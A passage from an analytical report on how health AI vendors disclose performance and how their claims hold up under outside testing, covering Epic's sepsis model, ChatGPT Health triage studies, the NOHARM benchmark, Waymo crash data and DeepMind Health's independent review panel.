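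The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports submitted using the OECD's form. Five more arrived in 2025. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that the OECD received 31 between June and September 2026, after it simplified the form. Participation is growing but remains small for a form open to any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI.

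*G7 AI transparency reporting* explains that companies serving consumers tended to publish model cards and system cards, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. A medical software company could therefore tell its hospital customers a great deal and still look secretive to a researcher. In their answers, organisations described both procedural and technical safeguards, and cybersecurity measures such as real-time monitoring were common. Most organisations told people when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or other ways to label AI-generated content.

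*The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Some companies wrote for regulators, others for customers, the public or their own staff. Many weren't sure how much detail to give, or whether the questions concerned a particular model or the whole company's policy. Many found the internal work of preparing a report, such as coordinating departments and clarifying who was responsible for what, as valuable as publishing it. A count of published facts would miss this benefit of voluntary reporting.

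At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They had a point, because a company that admits a weakness might score lower than one that keeps quiet. But the objection came from the organisations that the researchers would have ranked, and buyers need some way to compare vendors. The 2026 form makes this somewhat easier by adding tick-box answers that readers can count.

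The OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its answers, and no one else vouches for them. It warns that being listed doesn't certify that an organisation complies with the code. The form mainly covers practices, so a hospital could learn that a company tests for bias but would still need to ask what the tests found.

### Medical products that regulators have approved

Three studies suggest that there is no more public evidence about medical AI than about other AI, even though a regulator or an approved certifier has examined many of the products.

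Jana Fehr and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in Europe in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024). They took 14 radiology products that already had the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They searched each vendor's website, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about the product's development, testing, ethics and limits, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The median product scored 29% and the best 61%. Vendors said least about their training data, ethical matters such as patients' consent, and the circumstances in which the product might work badly.

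In 2025 Ariel Ong and colleagues reviewed 36 AI tools for analysing eye images that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Seven (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence. The other 29 had 131 published studies, but only about half gave the patients' age or sex, and about a fifth gave their ethnicity. Only 8% of the studies compared one AI tool with another, so a clinic choosing between two approved tools for diabetic eye disease would usually have had to run the comparison itself.

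The largest study examined the summaries that the FDA posts online when it authorises a device. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 of them on whether they gave 17 kinds of information, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the results. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

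The FDA may have had good evidence for these devices despite the low scores, because it sees the maker's full application. The public sees only a short summary, which the maker writes for most devices. Some of the products also do modest jobs, such as sharpening a scan, that may not need a study in patients. But if the number of cases a tool misses appears only in the confidential application, a hospital knows only that the FDA was satisfied and has to ask the vendor for the figure.

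### The best of ten tests

A company that runs several tests and reports only the best result can mislead its customers without publishing anything false. The size of the exaggeration is easy to calculate.

Suppose a sepsis tool catches 80% of cases, and its maker tests it at ten similar hospitals with about 180 sepsis patients each. Chance alone will make the results vary, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Each result has a roughly even chance of being above 80%, so the probability that all ten fall below it is about one in 1,024, and the best result will almost certainly overstate the share of cases the tool catches. If the results follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 4.6 percentage points, above the true rate. A maker that publishes only its best result can therefore expect to advertise a rate of about 84.6%.

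This difference means that the published share of missed cases is 15.4% when the real share is 20%, so the brochure leaves out nearly a quarter of the missed cases.

Now suppose that a rival has an equally good tool, tests it once and publishes whatever it finds. There are 11 results in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The company that picked from ten will therefore look better than its honest rival ten times out of 11. The more tests it runs, the worse this gets:

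| Tests the company ran | Expected exaggeration, in points | Chance of looking better than an equally good rival that tested once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 95% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 99% |

All of this can happen without the company intending it. Its staff may sincerely believe that the nine weaker results came from badly run hospitals. Choosing the most flattering of several measures has a similar effect, though a weaker one if the measures tend to rise and fall together. Developers can easily run many tests on a chatbot, because they can change the instructions, the settings or the grader and test it again the same afternoon.

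If the company published all ten results, their average would usually be within two points of the true value, a much better estimate than the rival's single test. So readers need to know how many tests the company ran as well as its best score, and only the company can tell them.

### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Nobody knows how often AI companies select their results like this, because outsiders rarely see the tests a company chose not to publish. Outsiders can see unpublished trials of antidepressants, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of all its relevant trials, including the failures, and the agency's reviews later become public.

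In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and four colleagues used the agency's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then looked for each trial in the medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if the drug had worked | Not published |
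|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) favoured the drug, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51%) did. The published articles exaggerated the average benefit over a placebo by about a third. The drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and his colleagues combined all the trials, so selective publication had made a modest benefit look larger and more reliable than it was.

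Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell who was to blame for the unpublished trials, because some companies may never have submitted an article and some journals may have rejected one. Journals also published 11 failed trials as if the drug had worked. These are particularly worrying for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by counting publications, because a checklist of published trials would have given credit for all 11.

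Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish a trial only if its organisers had put it on a public register before enrolling patients. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required their organisers to post the results, in most cases within a year of finishing. A register shows outsiders how many trials a company started, which they don't know for AI tests. If the entry names the main measure in advance, they can also see whether the company later switched to one with better results.

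Reporting has since improved, though less than the law intended. In 2022, Turner and other colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, journals had reported seven accurately, compared with three of 36 in the older group. Six were still unpublished, and two appeared as if they had succeeded. Published results exaggerated the average benefit about half as much as before, although 30 trials are too few to measure the change precisely.

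Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a more striking contrast in large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when all such trials were on the register, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, which may have made it harder to show that new treatments worked. Still, it seems unlikely that the treatments being tested got that much worse.

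Legal requirements to report also needed enforcement. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that of 4,209 clinical trials due to report results under the American law, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could have fined the sponsors of late trials more than $10,000 a day, but had not yet fined anyone.

A register for tests of health AI would help most with studies in real hospitals, which take months and involve too many people to be kept secret. It would help less with private tests of a chatbot, since a developer could run 50 of them, choose the version it liked and then register the 51st. A stronger rule would require the developer to register the test first and then run it once, on cases it has never seen.

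### What an index can't count

Transparency indexes, like lists of published articles, record what has been published but usually not whether it is true. If one vendor honestly reports that its tool misses 20% of sepsis cases and another falsely claims to miss 5%, both earn the same point. IBM's score of 95 shows that it answered nearly all of the questions, but does not measure whether its model would be safe on a ward.

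Companies can also learn how to score well on the index. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave them examples of good answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. This makes answers easier to compare, but it also means that a high score partly measures how much effort a company put into filling in the form. The two low averages are also not entirely independent, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study. But both teams published their scoring criteria, so sceptics can rescore the companies.

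Some companies say they have good reasons not to disclose information. For model weights, the most convincing reason is security, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. But a company can name the kinds of protection it uses without giving those details. Wang and colleagues point out that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, although no company satisfied all three. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed enough about their protections to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

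Privacy is an equally good reason not to publish patients' records or people's conversations with a chatbot, but it is a weaker reason to withhold totals. A report of one missed case among three patients with a rare disease might identify somebody, but a vendor can usually combine such small groups. OpenAI, for example, published its estimates of how many users were in crisis without exposing any conversations.

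Claims about trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. A full account of the training data could help a rival, or an author considering a copyright suit. IBM earned every point for describing how it built its model, which shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of that model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more has more to protect. Some companies gave weaker reasons for avoiding the index. One said that its staff were too busy, and another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, although such companies got the three highest scores.

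None of these reasons applies to the facts that matter most to patients. Publishing a sepsis tool's error rate in children wouldn't help a thief, identify any child or reveal how the tool works. It could cost the vendor a sale if a children's hospital read the figure and bought a better tool.

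## Do published results hold up when outsiders test the systems?

The sepsis tool in the earlier examples is fictional, but Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, sells a real one. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outsiders have tested it several times since, so it is one of the few health AI products for which we can compare the maker's figures with independent results.

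### Epic's sepsis model

Epic reported in a fact sheet that its sepsis prediction model was between 76% and 83% accurate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and reported an accuracy of 63% in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (June 2021).

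Both figures are a measure called the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. The measure is not the share of sepsis cases that the model catches. NHLBI, the government institute that helped fund the research, confused the two in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, which called the model "63% effective" at detecting sepsis early.

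The number of sepsis cases the model catches depends on the score at which it raises an alert. At the threshold the Michigan team used, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, or 67%, and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. The patient had sepsis in only about 840 of those stays, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first covid patient, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

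Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*). That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the 63% doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (statement quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Earlier treatment could have saved some of them. But only about one in 38 patients with an alert belonged to this group, and nurses can't tell in advance which patients those are.

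The company and the researchers got different figures partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, while the University of Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in, when an alert comes too late to help.

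When a later evaluation used only data from before patients had received any treatment or medical test, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who orders a blood test or an antibiotic probably suspects an infection already, so the model may have been detecting the doctor's suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that work began in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so that study can't be the whole reason for the change. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. Epic also trains it on data from each hospital's own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

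This time Epic's figures held up. Epic told a group of researchers, including some from the 2021 study, that its own tests had given 83% to 86%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then reported 82% to 92% across four health systems and 227,091 hospital visits. The old version scored 65% to 84% in the same health systems.

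The new model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

### Accurate scores that mislead

The 2026 test of Epic's second model also shows how an accurate result can mislead a hospital. On Epic's advice, the test excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients probably arrived with sepsis, which no tool could have warned of early, but a hospital that relies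 on the 60% figure may overestimate how many cases the model will catch.

The results also depend on what researchers count. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a long stay produces hundreds of scores. Researchers can check whether the model ever flagged the right patients during their stay, or whether each individual score was right. At Michigan, the first method gives 82% and the second 72%. Many researchers use the first, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. It suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

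A vendor can also truthfully report the same accuracy for a tool in two hospitals when its alarms are much less likely to be real in one of them. Suppose the tool catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 12% of other patients, roughly as the new model did at Oregon Health & Science University. Sepsis developed in 6.4% of the patients counted there. Among 1,000 such patients, the tool would raise 38 correct alarms and 112 false ones, so a quarter of its alarms would be real. In a hospital where only 1.8% of patients develop sepsis, it would raise 11 correct alarms and 118 false ones per 1,000 patients, and only 8% would be real.

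### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

Tests of chatbots are harder to interpret because how a researcher asks a question can change the answer. The best-known dispute concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it told people with emergencies to go to hospital.

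In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading remark (such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. In each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

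Three physicians had decided beforehand which answers were acceptable, and half of the cases had a single right answer. Among those cases, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was less urgent care than the patient needed. It also advised a doctor's visit for 65% of the people who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

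All 64 emergency responses came from four cases covering only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health got all four right.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
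| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Including the textbook emergencies would have made the headline figure 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because testing it on sixteen variants of one asthma attack provides almost no evidence of how it would handle a different emergency, such as a burst appendix.

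The asthma failure is still worrying. In the version with measurements, the patient had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health described his slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then gave reasons why he could wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay.

The other results are less alarming. In borderline cases, where two answers were acceptable, a misleading remark raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%, but nearly all the new answers were still acceptable. The researchers found no significant difference by race, although they had too little data to rule out a substantial one.

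The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health's banner directing users to a US suicide crisis line. It appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in. Even without the banner, ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as reasonable.

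In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". There is strong evidence that the alerts were inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they were inverted. They appeared in one of the six cases in which the patient had a method of self-harm in mind and in three of the other eight.

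An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold as they did in the study, and called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". That may be right, but only OpenAI could demonstrate this, because it holds the real conversations.

### The reply about forced answers

Researchers in Australia had raised a similar objection that March and tested it. The Mount Sinai prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The Australian team tested five models on its own asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models got it right every time in both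 formats.

The team first concluded that the format had caused the failures and that natural conversation "rescues" the chatbots' judgement. It then ran a more careful experiment with the original 60 cases, which undid much of that conclusion. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, report both experiments and withdraw the general claim. In the second one, they put the cases to six models in four formats:

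| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the emergencies, free answers now did worse than letter answers. But some of the answers counted as "under-triage" gave fairly sensible advice. A typical free answer told the diabetic patient to check his blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale has no option for "today", so the two AI models that graded the answers put this under "24 to 48 hours". Three-fifths of all the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to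 check or report, and over a third asked a question, which the patient could answer in a real conversation.

The reply's main weakness is that it did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. The six models it tested were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini. ChatGPT Health's higher failure rate could simply mean that it used a weaker model. Two of the six models were also the graders, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the free answers to the rewritten cases.

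Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran only the basic variant of each case, with a white male patient, no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies on those variants, and they argue that this 25% should be compared with their 16.7%. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because the basic variant of the symptoms-only asthma case happens to be the only one of 16 that it answered correctly.

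The teams also disagree about medicine. The physician who checked the Australian team's work doubted that a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department. That was one doctor's opinion, and both that doctor and the three physicians who set the original answers co-authored the studies they were judging for.

I think both papers support only fairly narrow conclusions. The Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health, over three days in January, repeatedly underrated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack when it had to answer by picking a letter. The Australian team's reply makes it hard to use 52% as a failure rate for chatbots in general, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. The reply also doesn't address the suicide banner, because the banner is part of the app and the Australian team used models outside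 it.

 

Mount Sinai said in February that its researchers would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Meanwhile, other teams have tested newer models on different emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. Two authors work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings.

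Results for breathing problems were more mixed. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven for Grok 4.1. These rates are much lower than 52%, but neither study used the Mount Sinai cases or the ChatGPT Health app, so they don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the asthma problem.

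### Severe errors in advice to doctors

The NOHARM benchmark covers the parts of medical advice beyond choosing a level of urgency: which tests to order, which drugs to start or stop, what to tell the patient and when to see them again. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. They have since added models from 2026, and the paper now covers 45 models and four tools built for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering.

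For each case, the team listed dozens of actions a doctor might take, for a total of 4,249 across all cases, and had three physicians rate each one from 1 to 9. A model makes an error if it recommends an action the physicians rated harmful or leaves out one they rated necessary. The error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most serious rating.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her blood pressure became unstable and she turned blue. Her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel it and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The answer from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was to go ahead, but more slowly and with protective drugs.

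The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst model reduced the risk by about a third and the best by more than nine-tenths. The tools built for clinicians made the fewest severe errors as a group. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a busy doctor to spot because an incomplete answer can be worded as confidently as a complete one.

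These percentages describe a difficult set of cases and don't predict how many patients will come to harm. The automated grader was also strict. If a model implied a follow-up appointment without mentioning it, the grader often counted that as an omission, although most doctors would have arranged one anyway.

Wu and colleagues also guarded against leaked test questions more carefully than most. They published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see how memorisation would affect scores, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both got nearly perfect scores on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the models under evaluation showed that pattern.

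A randomised study by Wu and colleagues partly supports OpenAI's report that physicians rated ChatGPT's answers above those that other physicians wrote without AI. In the study, 101 doctors wrote plans for NOHARM cases, sometimes with GPT-5.4 and sometimes without AI. They did better with GPT-5.4, but still scored below many of the models working alone. On average they exchanged fewer than two messages per case with it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

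### People who use chatbots

Members of the public benefited even less from AI help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what care was needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

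| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its chatbot recognises 95% of these illnesses even though its customers would be better off using a search engine.

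The transcripts partly explain the gap. Many people left out important symptoms, perhaps because they didn't know which ones mattered. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but roughly half of the people who received a right answer didn't use it. This was partly because the chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were right, and left the user to choose. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

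Bean and colleagues tested two ways a company might have predicted this result without recruiting people, and neither worked. Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another AI model, named a relevant condition 61% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. This is a reason for caution about Transluce's simulated users too, though Transluce measured how chatbots behave, not whether people follow their advice.

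The data from the British experiment come from August to October 2024. Today's models are far better and may ask more useful questions and give clearer advice. The NOHARM study used a much newer model, but it isn't a retest because its participants were doctors, who know which details to mention. A retest would need to repeat the British experiment with current chatbots and ordinary users. This should be fairly cheap, since the original participants received £2.25 each.

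### Waymo's crash figures

These studies all measure advice on invented or disguised cases, or alerts on a ward. None counts injuries among a product's users, as researchers can for driverless cars. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. In a 2025 journal article, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They reported 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has continued to update its figures online as its fleet has grown.

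Waymo analysed its own crashes, but outsiders can check much of the work. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. Waymo's downloadable data include the federal report numbers, so anyone can compare the data with the federal reports and look for crashes that Waymo left out of its analysis. If Waymo also left a crash out of its federal reports, it would violate the reporting requirement.

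The federal order that requires crash reports doesn't require Waymo to publish its mileage. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage, so critics still depend partly on what Waymo chooses to publish. Companies can also ask the agency to keep their description of a crash confidential, as Tesla has done.

The comparison also depends on how often humans crash. Police never hear about many minor accidents, whereas Waymo has to report even small ones. Its researchers therefore raise the human figure for injury crashes, using a government estimate that 32% go unreported. That seems fair, but it makes Waymo's advantage larger. If Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted human figure, it would have only 71% fewer than the unadjusted one. Critics can recalculate the result without the adjustment, which they can't do with OpenAI's 71% fall in flagged factual problems.

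Insurance claims provide another check. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo also helped write this study, but people who file claims have good reason to report an injury.

OpenAI reports that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, a rough equivalent of mileage for cars, but nobody collects the equivalent of crash reports. Harm from a chatbot's advice would be harder to record than a crash, which leaves a damaged car and often a second driver who wants compensation. If a man dies of asthma after a chatbot told him to see a doctor the next day, there may be no sign that he ever asked it. Emergency departments could start by asking patients who delayed coming in whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it told them.

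## What happens when outsiders find fault?

Epic disputed the University of Michigan's study of its sepsis model and later replaced the model, but the researchers could not force it to act. Other companies have fixed the fault, attacked the person who found it, or ended the arrangement that gave outsiders access. A few have had to answer to a law enforcement agency. The same company can do several of these at once.

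### What DeepMind Health fixed

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched its medical unit in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, which is sudden and can be fatal. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula, though DeepMind hoped to add AI later. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to help test Streams.

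DeepMind expected suspicion of anything that connected Google with medical records, so its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman invited nine outsiders to scrutinise its health unit. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually generous terms in its first annual report. Suleyman picked the members himself, but they were unpaid, signed no secrecy agreement and could talk freely to the press. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for experts of their own choosing. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year, and DeepMind had no say over its contents.

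The panel hired a security firm to examine the app, the servers and the data centre, and published its reports. The firm found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit. It replied that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

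A year later, the second report from the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) described how the company had responded:

| Problem raised in 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| The app gave no warning when it lost its signal | DeepMind had added a warning |
| An ambiguous yes-or-no button asked staff whether they would see a patient | DeepMind had replaced it with three options |
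| Eleven security weaknesses | DeepMind had fixed some and planned to fix others |
| Little engagement with the public | DeepMind had held events and set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers |
| Staff phones might spread infection | DeepMind replied that this was the hospitals' responsibility |
| Poor explanation of its relationship with Google | The panel found the gap as conspicuous as before |

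This is a good record for a panel with no power to order anything, and the changes to the app probably made it safer. But the panel was a little generous about security. It said DeepMind Health had dealt with the weaknesses, but in its reply the company listed one fix as partly complete and two as still planned.

The panel also paid for a legal opinion on the transfer of patients' records. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, accused DeepMind of using the panel's report as an alibi. That seems harsh, since the ruling was consistent with the lawyer's conclusion. But the panel reviewed only DeepMind, so patients needed the regulator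 to tell them whether the hospital should have handed over their records.

In its second report, the panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break its promises, or if a new chief executive dropped them. The unit's website promised, for example, that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel didn't object to the cloud's security, but it wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. It also asked DeepMind Health to publish its business model and find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by Alphabet.

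Meanwhile the panel had accepted changes to its terms. Members would receive about £6,000 a year, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new appointments. The panel would also give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual review. Each change was reasonable, since unpaid members struggled with the workload and a company needs time to reply, but together they gave DeepMind somewhat more influence over the panel.

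### How the panel ended

Five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patients' data, but they didn't mention the panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reports that a company spokesperson described the panel as a structure for a UK entity that was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. The panel closed, and Huppert writes that neither Google Health nor DeepMind has since used an equivalent.

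A reorganisation is a plausible explanation for DeepMind's closure of the panel, and there is no good evidence that the company meant to silence it. But the panel had asked for commitments that would hold whatever Alphabet decided, and a decision by Alphabet ended the company's commitment to the panel itself. Suleyman had preferred a simple pledge to a long legal agreement, which gave the members a great deal of freedom but no right to continue, or even to publish a final report on the move to Google.

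Refusing secrecy agreements also limited what the panel members could learn. Huppert found that DeepMind Health could tell them anything about itself, but nobody could tell them about Alphabet's confidential plans, which presumably included the move to Google. A future panel could agree to keep such plans secret for a limited time and remain free to publish everything else, much as Transluce's contracts set terms for both access and publication.

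Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked but didn't last long enough, or become well known enough, for the public to rely on it. He also complains that journalists, used to sanitised reports, took the panel's modest criticisms as hints of something worse. Such coverage would discourage companies from inviting frank criticism.

### Babylon and its uninvited tester

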